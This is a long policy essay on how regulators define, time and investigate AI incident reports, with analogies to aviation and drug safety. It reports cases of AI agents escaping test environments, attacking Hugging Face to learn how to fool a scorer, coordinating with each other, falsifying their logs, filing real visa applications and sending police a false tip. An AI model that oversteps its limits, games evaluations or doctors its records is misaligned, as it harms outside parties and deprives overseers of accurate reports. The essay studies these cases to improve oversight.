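The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If an agent tries to email a stranger and a network rule blocks it, the company has had a near miss. The agencies recommend that companies set criteria and severity scores for both kinds of event in advance. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report trouble caused by a company's agents.

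This definition would give regulators much more than the state laws do, but it covers disobedience rather than ability. Suppose a customer asks a model to break into a water plant's control systems, as an experiment on the customer's own equipment, and the model succeeds. No one at the developer knew it could do this. It would not be a control incident, because the model did what the customer asked, and probably not a cybersecurity incident either, because the owner authorised the attack.

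All ten practices are voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the isolated environments in which companies test models. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update the agency's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify how developers, the companies that deploy models and their users should divide responsibility.

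### Mandatory without a penalty

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House had taken a much harder line. On 9 October, its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, said that AI companies had to disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force indicated that this was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its statement did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement.

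The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The defence official Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The voluntary guidance came out on 16 October, so within about a week the federal government had told companies both that reporting was mandatory and that it was optional.

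A company that failed to report an incident would probably not be breaking any federal law, but it could still face consequences. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and the government had already put temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also signed a White House accord in September that committed them to controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Such informal pressure can work well on a handful of companies that want the government's goodwill, but it works less well on a company that thinks nobody will find out. It also leaves officials without a definition to cite when a company says that an event was too minor to mention.

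### Hugging Face and the fourth category

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block requests to attack software. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

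A senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its elements.

The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Or they may simply have used every means they could find to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. An outside investigation later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived the company.

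The exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The law excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", not in every test. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and, as far as anyone knows, did not plan for an attack on a real company.

The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that can break into a company unaided is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in AI also make it more dangerous, and this break-in came nowhere near killing 50 people. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably advise that the event was not reportable, even if the models had plainly deceived the company.

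Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived the company and whether the event points to a greater risk. A company often can't tell either without the information that an incident report is supposed to produce. Under their proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but incidents without either could also qualify.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed California's compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. The threshold is a separate obstacle, and lowering it would not make an event reportable if the event does not meet the definition of an incident.

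The New York and Illinois laws use the same words as California's, so they would probably lead to the same result once they take effect. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the AI breakouts so far has clearly met the threshold. They also note that the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI system acts by itself. Most of the known attacks didn't expose personal data, so data breach laws offer little help.

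This case is easy to classify under the federal guidance. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software in a test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was a control incident with OpenAI's agents as the source. It was also a cybersecurity incident with Hugging Face's systems as the target.

In the EU, whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on how one reads "serious incident". Fischer and Presta argue that the AI Act's definition may not cover it, since the break-in didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but warn that the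 Act may not cover future incidents.

The dispute had little effect here because OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the uncertainty seems to have affected other cases. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not file a report when its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Nor did it report a May incident at RubyGems, a public software registry, where independent researchers said its agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly. Officials would find it hard to prove this interpretation wrong because the Act is vague about severity.

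### Twenty visa applications

Between May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 applications for US visas on a live State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found and submitted the real one. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The next day it published a report that described several incidents without naming the systems affected.

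This case is further from the state definition than the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and a few incomplete forms do not show an increased risk of catastrophe. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task, and there is no sign that it was trying to deceive Anthropic. If the model was one of the many that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2026, California's duty to report did not cover it.

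The filings don't fit the EU's definition either. They did not endanger anyone's health or property, and it would be hard to call them a serious cybersecurity breach, because the State Department said its systems had never been compromised. Article 73 doesn't apply to this case or to the break-in at Hugging Face, because it covers high-risk systems on the European market, not models that a laboratory is testing.

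*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) finds that the filings look a lot like a control incident. Nobody told the model to use the real website, and Anthropic had meant to confine it to a practice environment. A lawyer could dispute only the word "significant". One stray form might not be significant, but 20 applications to a government department over four months surely should count.

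Hoefer also says that this was not a conventional cyber intrusion, since no one hacked the model and the model did not hack the website. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident is a little broader, because it includes violations of acceptable use policies. If the website's terms banned false or automated applications, the filings might count as both kinds of incident.

The same event is therefore clearly an incident under voluntary guidance but not under the laws that bind companies. It showed that a model that meets an obstacle in a practice environment may look for a way to complete the task in the real world, and may do so many times before anyone notices. An official responsible for banks or hospitals would want to know this before those institutions started giving similar agents real work.

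### Three clocks

A deadline of 72 hours sounds strict, but its effect depends on when the counting starts. Three dates matter: when the event occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer notified someone. The total delay is the sum of two gaps:

total delay = (detection − occurrence) + (notification − detection)

Reporting deadlines limit only the time between detecting an incident and reporting it, and detection itself can take much longer. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's test models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

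The false tip was almost certainly not reportable under any of the laws above. If it had been, Anthropic would have met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery but might have missed New York's. Detectives could have spent the whole summer investigating a murder that a model had made up, and no reporting deadline, however short, would have alerted them, because Anthropic did not know until late September that there was anything to report.

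The second gap was the problem in Australia. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI then waited a month to tell the government, and did so by emailing an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

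If California's law had covered the breach, its 15-day deadline would have passed halfway through that month. New York's deadline is less certain, because its 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the law before its final amendment. A company that was still investigating could argue that it had not determined this yet, so a slow investigation could give it longer to report in New York than in California.

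Splitting the report in two can fix this. A company would send a brief notice as soon as it had good reason to suspect an incident, and a full account once it had finished investigating. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases in which a full report would hinder efforts to stop the damage. Some first notices will be false alarms, and officials would have to accept that without treating the company as careless.

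Sometimes the developer isn't the first to detect an incident. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED. In another case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google made this public almost two months later, after a question from the *Wall Street Journal* prompted it to. The state laws require the developer to report, although a laboratory running a test may be the first to see what went wrong. Contracts requiring testers to tell the developer within a day would close part of this gap, and lawmakers could close the rest by requiring testers to report too.

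The federal guidance lists notifying the affected parties, the government and the public as three separate practices. In the Australian case, the government was also the victim, so one correctly addressed message could have served both purposes. In the Philadelphia case, the police needed to know urgently so that they could drop the tip, while a regulator needed to know that a model had contacted the authorities without anyone asking it to. A law that requires only a report to a regulator would not ensure that the police are told.

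Of the three dates, New York requires companies to report only the date of the incident. If regulators required all three in every report, including the date of detection, they could calculate how long each company typically takes to notice what its own agents are doing. A company that takes ten weeks probably has more incidents that it has not noticed yet.

### Harm usually comes last

Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by generating more information about the risks. Most of the law's incident categories work against that purpose, because they require a report only after the kind of event that the information was meant to help prevent. Arnold and Llerena add that if a model killed 50 people, the government would already know about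 it.

An ability that nobody foresaw tends to appear first in something odd and fairly harmless, such as a message board on a stranger's website or a visa application from nobody. Suppose that each such event has a probability p of causing reportable harm, and that the events are independent. The chance that n events go by without a single report is:

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 500, there is an 82% chance that the first 100 events produce no report, and on average the first report comes with the 500th event. A rule that covered harmless events would produce a report after the first event, if the developer noticed it. The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats p as fixed, when p will probably rise. As companies give agents more money, more permissions and more important work, the same behaviour is more likely to hurt someone.

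When California passed SB 53, none of the leading companies had models that could have reached its thresholds for a report, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee. Within a year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their agents had acted without authorisation, but it was not clear that the law required them to report any of these events. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no reports, officials cannot tell from that alone whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are not reporting.

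Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI opposed SB 53 as a bill but now wants California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

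### The case for narrow triggers

California's narrow definition was partly deliberate. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. There are good reasons to limit reporting, and a wider rule would have to address them.

One problem is the volume of reports. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and take a significant uninstructed action in one of every 100,000. That makes 100 control incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. If officials spent two hours on each report, this company alone would occupy about 45 full-time staff, more than a third as many as the EU's AI Office had in late 2025. Most reports would describe something minor, such as an agent opening the wrong file, and a serious one could easily sit unread for weeks.

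Unless a reporting rule defines what counts as one incident, nobody would be able to compare figures between companies. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board where they exchanged notes, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The law could treat this as one incident or as 700. The visa applications could be one incident, two (for May and August) or 20.

Companies also need to know what the law requires of them. A developer that has 72 hours to decide whether to report, and faces a fine of up to $1 million if it decides wrongly, can check fairly easily whether anyone has died, but it is much harder to judge whether an agent's action was "significant" or an ability was "unexpected". Those words work in voluntary guidance, where mistakes carry no penalty. Existing laws weaken this argument, though, because the deception category in the state laws and the word "serious"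 in the AI Act are already as vague as anything in the proposals to replace them.

Candid reports also expose companies to legal risk. A good incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. If a wider reporting trigger required companies to write more of these reports, they might write them more defensively, or investigate less thoroughly so that they had less to report.

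The weakest objection is that filing takes too much work. The reports that New York requires contain four items, and an engineer who already understood the event could write one in an hour. Arnold and Llerena conclude that when a report requires little, the law can demand one for a wide range of events, and that lawmakers should save the narrow categories for disclosures that take real work. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and let agencies refine the rules over time. An event that is startling this year may be routine next year, when officials will have learned all they can from it. New York's office can make rules, but it can't easily use them to widen a definition that the legislature wrote.

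A workable reporting rule might sort events by where they happen. If an agent acts without instructions on someone else's system, as in all four cases here, the developer would have to send a short notice to the system's owner and the regulator within three days of suspecting it. If the event stays inside the company, the developer would include it in a monthly count by type, with a sentence or two on any type it had not seen before. This would keep trivial cases out of the urgent notices. Companies also wouldn't have to decide in the first few days whether a model had deceived them or brought a catastrophe closer.

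Such a rule would still miss abilities that models show when they are following instructions. To catch those, lawmakers could also require developers to report any demonstration that a model can do something dangerous that its last risk assessment ruled out or never considered. The developer would have to tell the regulator within days of finding out. A company can check a demonstration against its risk assessment much more easily than it can decide what counts as deception. The developer would then have to report the customer's discovery that a model could break into water plants, even though nobody had been hurt and the model had followed its instructions.

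## Turning incidents and near misses into knowledge

Wider reporting duties would give officials many more reports, but more reports would not by themselves amount to a warning. In May 2026, METR published a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in-house. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents had broken out of test environments, given themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. In July, OpenAI's agents did much the same on a far larger scale when they attacked Hugging Face.

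The 44 incidents were public, but nobody outside the companies had the job of working out what they had in common and getting developers to change their tests. To turn reports into a warning, someone has to:

1. keep the records of what the agents did
2. reconstruct the events in order
3. find the causes, including why nobody stopped the agents sooner
4. compare the case with others, to see whether it is a freak or part of a pattern
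5. pass the lesson on to everyone who could have the same accident
6. check that the company has fixed the problem

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, which investigators use to review single cases and to look for patterns across many.

Keeping the records is the cheapest step. Investigators mainly need transcripts, which show what each agent read, did and wrote in its reasoning. If a company runs 50,000 agents in a test and each produces 100 million tokens, the transcripts take up 20 terabytes at about four bytes per token, which costs roughly $400 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Storing transcripts of a company's own tests usually avoids the privacy problems of storing customers' conversations. Companies should also keep a copy of the exact model involved, so that investigators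 can run it again.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn in a short time. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, questioned staff and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

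OpenAI had a large say in the terms of the investigation. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators give an earlier start date, 26 June, but focused mostly on that week. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

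The investigators' main contribution was to correct OpenAI's initial report that its agents were after the answers to their hacking test. They found that, within hours of discovering one another, the agents could already produce the answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, because they worried that it might disqualify answers obtained by cheating.

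To prevent a repeat, OpenAI would need to protect more than the answers, because agents trying to fool a scorer may go after anything that shows how it works, including the company's own records. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only on a small scale. Companies therefore need to store such records where agents cannot reach them.

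The inquiry also showed how much the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Together they achieved things that the investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Testers who examined one agent at a time would have missed this.

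In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI said the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from the hardest 22% of the test. OpenAI also found that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training. Before the inquiry, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it, with investigators able to run the models themselves and search the training data. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened during training.

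There are good reasons to doubt that an inquiry on these terms can be fully independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, decided most of what they would look at, and could have refused an investigation altogether. METR also depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models in its other work. GovAI, an AI policy research group, criticises the investigations of recent incidents as "limited" and "voluntary", and says that their narrow scope left important questions open. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI calls voluntary reports from companies "insufficient" and wants officials to have the power to investigate serious incidents.

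These criticisms apply more to what the inquiry left out than to what it found. The investigators published embarrassing details, and a company trying to control the story is unlikely to have given them the agents' raw reasoning. Time was probably a greater constraint. Even if all three had spent six eight-hour days on site only reading, they would have had less than seven minutes for each of about 1,300 transcripts. They sorted the material partly with software, which they admit was unreliable at distinguishing some kinds of activity. METR says that a full investigation could take weeks or months but that a narrower one can establish the basic facts sooner, so regulators should ask for both.

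### Comparing one case with another

A single investigation cannot show how common a problem is. Sidhu and colleagues found that organisations define, monitor and classify AI incidents inconsistently, which makes later analysis less accurate. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* provides 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that officials in different countries can at least compare incidents described in the same terms.

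Even with common definitions, raw counts mislead. If one developer reports 40 incidents and another reports 10, the first may have more dangerous agents or it may simply look harder. Regulators can estimate how many incidents a company misses if it has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose automatic monitoring finds n₁ incidents, staff find n₂, and m appear on both lists. If the two methods work independently, the total number is about:

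N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If a company's monitoring finds 60 incidents, its staff find 30, and 12 are on both lists, there were probably about 150 in all. The company found 78 of them and missed 72. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. For AI incidents, the estimate is usually too low, because monitoring and staff both tend to catch the obvious incidents and miss the well-hidden ones. But a company could report the two counts and the overlap without revealing secrets, and an official would learn more from them than from the number of incidents found alone.

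### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI published seven recommendations for better incident reporting. Each would close a gap in the current rules but also has a drawback.

| Recommendation | Gap it would close | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The binding rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois leave them out | Many more reports, most of them minor |
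| Cover training, testing and internal use | Dangerous behaviour often appears before release, and EU coverage is unclear | Regulators would hold secrets about unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Companies decide whether outsiders may investigate, and what | Scarce experts, and deep access to company systems |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Victims often can't tell whose agent attacked them | New identification systems, which criminals would evade |
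| Specify what data developers must preserve | Companies may delete evidence before anyone asks for it | Storage, security and some loss of privacy |
| Try out safe harbours | Companies fear that candour will be used against them | Careless companies may escape some penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Nobody outside the company has to check the fixes, and other developers may repeat the mistake | Inspectors' time, and the risk that details help attackers or competitors |

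Lawmakers should start with preserving data, because it costs little and every investigation depends on it. Independent investigations would be the most valuable addition, and they would be affordable if officials reserved them for serious cases. If each took three people six weeks, investigating 44 incidents a year would need only about 17 full-time staff. Finding 17 people who have the necessary skills and don't already work for an AI company would be harder than funding them.

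The Hugging Face case shows why tracing agents matters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, after it had already contacted the FBI. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI took until 20 July to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. If the agents' traffic had carried a mark of its origin, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack. Agents trying to hide might remove such a mark, so companies would have to add it in a part of the network the agents do not control.

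Fixes are also hard to check, because agents can influence one another. If a company changes its test environment, runs 1,000 agents in it and sees no attack, the rule of three puts the highest plausible attack rate at 0.3%, but only if the runs are independent. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack because others had started it, so 1,000 agents that can find one another may count as only one run. Inspectors should instead ask the company to repeat the whole experiment many times, with impossible tasks, plenty of computing power and every outside connection simulated.

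### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn other pilots.

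The American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report in confidence anything that seemed unsafe. They now send about 100,000 reports a year, and have sent more than 2 million since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove names, look for hazards, send out alerts and put reports in a public database.

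Pilots also have good reason to report, because one who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection is narrow. It does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it is not open to a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

An AI version would also need to separate those who collect reports from those who punish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. Individual engineers should be able to report too, as pilots can without asking their airline's lawyers, because an engineer might notice a near miss long before the company decided to report it. Anonymity would be harder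 to protect than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so experts could often guess whose model was involved even if the company's name were removed.

### Under-reporting of drugs and devices

The US Food and Drug Administration receives about two million reports a year of suspected harm from drugs. Manufacturers must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, while doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Congressional auditors found in 1986 that hospitals reported less than 1% of medical device problems to the agency and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress later required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

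Drug regulators can still learn from such incomplete data by comparing proportions. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / A) / (b / B)

Here, a is the number of reports of a particular reaction to the drug in question, and A is the number of reports of any kind about that drug. The corresponding numbers for all other drugs are b and B. Suppose 12 of 80 reports about an AI model involve an agent contacting strangers without instructions, compared with 90 of 3,000 reports about all other models. The proportions are 15% and 3%, so the ratio is 5. Drug safety analysts often take a closer look when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is not just chance.

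This method works without knowing how many people use the model or how many incidents go unreported, as long as people are about equally likely to report each kind of event. That assumption fails after a news story draws attention to one problem. The method also needs categories, and an ability that nobody foresaw doesn't have one yet, so a regulator looking for unforeseen capabilities should assign its best analysts to read the reports filed under "other".

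### When the model is gone before the analysis

An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a pattern in its incidents is still useful if it takes two years to find. Airlines have flown versions of the Boeing 737 since the 1960s. AI developers replace their models much faster. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to Fable 5 in about four months.

The time it takes to collect enough reports to see a pattern is roughly:

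t = k / (λ × r)

A pattern takes about k/(λr) months to appear, where k is the number of reports that analysts need, λ is the number of events per month and r is the share of events that people report. If a model causes a type of event 50 times a month, users report 6% of them and analysts need 12 reports, the pattern takes four months to appear. An investigation might take another two months. By then, many customers may have moved to a newer model, and the finding could be mostly of historical interest.

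However, many causes of an incident remain after the model is replaced. The Hugging Face attack involved two different models, and its causes included impossible tasks and a test environment that wasn't properly sealed. A new model in the same environment would have the same opportunities. Analysts should therefore group reports by training method, type of task, tool and permission as well as by model. Aviation investigators do something similar when they find a badly designed runway that confuses the crews of every kind of aircraft.

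Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can also put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times, changing one thing each time. If the model attacks outside systems in 30% of runs when its task is impossible, but almost never when the task is solvable, they have found a cause in days. METR would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes, though retraining a large model is expensive. Investigators can do none of this if the company has deleted the model or won't let them run it.

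### Candour and liability

Since plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a candid report against the company that wrote it, silence may look cheaper. Suppose an incident would cost the company an amount L in fines and damages if the facts came out. If it stays silent, the facts come out anyway with probability q, and it then pays an extra penalty S for hiding them. A company that cares only about money will report if:

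L < q × (L + S)

If L is $10 million and q is 10%, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $90 million before reporting costs a company less than concealment. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A safe harbour that reduced the cost of reporting to $2 million would lower the necessary penalty to $10 million. Companies also care about their reputation and officials' goodwill, so many will report even if the penalty is smaller. But the example shows why a safe harbour works best together with a penalty for concealment. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a "stick" and immunity in return for audits and disclosure as a "carrot", and lawmakers can use both.

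The White House has been moving from threats towards incentives. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force told companies that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reported. On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for developers' incident reports, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. It also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the meeting recommended 12 months of limited liability for AI companies. However, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters had described only a discussion, which created no new legal protection.

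In a memo on 7 December, the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies immediately and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" about cyber threats (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have a year to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

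This falls well short of a safe harbour for AI developers. Each agency still has to decide what to offer, and a memo to federal agencies does not stop victims or state attorneys general from suing. The memo concerns cyber threats, so it may not help a company whose agent did something strange without attacking anything. An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 11 December. It was also designed for sharing technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not explanations of why a company's own model misbehaved.

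Critics of such protection argue that it shields negligence. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further, making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If passed, it would give companies a stronger reason to prevent incidents, but also to keep quiet about them.

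Giving companies immunity from all liability when they report an incident would leave them with less reason to spend money on safety, and victims would pay for the damage. A narrower promise avoids most of this problem. Regulators could agree not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence for a fine, while victims could still sue and officials could still punish the company using other evidence. As in aviation, the promise would not cover deliberate violations, and a company that kept repeating the same failure would lose it.

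Protecting victims who report is easier to justify than protecting developers. A hospital that reports an attack by an AI agent usually did not create the danger, and its report may be the first sign of what a model can do. Officials could offer hospitals and banks generous protection now, and test narrower protection for developers for a year or two to see whether reports become more frequent and candid.

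### When one report is enough

Officials can't always wait for a pattern of reports. If the first report shows that a model can shut down a power station, the second may describe an actual attack. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while reporting near misses would be voluntary. That division is reasonable for deciding what companies must report, but it is a poor guide to which reports officials should read first, because a harmless event can reveal a more dangerous ability than a fatal one.

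China's Emergency Response Law, which covers disasters and accidents, has a better basis for setting priorities. In the monitoring and warning phase, which comes before response and rescue, officials grade many kinds of emergency from blue (lowest) to red (highest). The grade depends on how urgent the event is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do, so an event can get a high grade before anyone is hurt.

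For an AI incident, an official should escalate a single report if any of these is true:

- The agent or attacker is still active, or nobody knows whether it has stopped.
- The model did something that its last risk assessment ruled out or never considered.
- Other companies use the same model, tool or test environment and could have the same accident.
- Only luck or a single safeguard prevented severe harm.

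Officials should require less evidence to investigate a report than to order a disruptive response. If a response costs C and would prevent harm of size H, it is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds C/H. For an attack that would cause $1 billion in harm, spending $100,000 to have specialists examine the report makes sense if that chance is above 1 in 10,000. Asking hospitals to take systems offline, at a cost of $100 million, would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 10%.

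Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July met at least the first of these criteria, because nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the agents had stopped, and OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. An official who asked every leading developer that day to search its records might have found the source before 20 July. The official would have needed only a list of people to call and an agreement that they would answer, not proof that a catastrophe was near.

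Regulators also need to share some reports across borders, because a developer, the people harmed by its agents and the regulator with the best information may be in different countries. Bastians and Herbosch note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows European regulators to share incident information with their American counterparts. American regulators could therefore receive a report that a company has to file in the EU, even if no American law requires the company to report the incident, if a European official recognises the report's importance and sends it on.

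## Checking information that comes from developers

Regulators mostly receive information that developers noticed and chose to pass on. A developer's staff design the tests, read the monitoring alerts and decide which events to report. If they misunderstand a danger, the same misunderstanding can make them miss it at all three steps, and regulators may mistake the lack of warnings for three independent pieces of evidence that the system is safe.

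### When several channels share a blind spot

Suppose a company's tests would miss a certain kind of hazard with probability 0.4, its monitoring with probability 0.5 and its incident reports with probability 0.6. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the hazard is:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Regulators would then hear of 88 in every 100 such hazards. But suppose nobody at the company has considered that a model might hire people to do what it can't do itself. Then nobody writes a test for this, sets up an alert or recognises it when it first happens. In the worst case, monitoring and incident reports miss every hazard that the tests miss, and regulators hear of only the 60 in every 100 that the tests catch.

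Better monitoring would not help in that worst case. If the company reduced the share of hazards that monitoring misses from 50% to 40%, monitoring would only catch more of the hazards that the tests already catch. An outside check that missed 70% of hazards, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share of hazards that every check misses from 40% to 28%. Independence therefore matters as much as accuracy, and a fairly inaccurate outside source can be more useful than an improved internal one.

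Nobody has measured where real companies fall between 12% and 40%. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that outsiders add a lot, since the company had stopped the break-in days before OpenAI found in its own records that its agents were responsible.

### The EU's first formal questions

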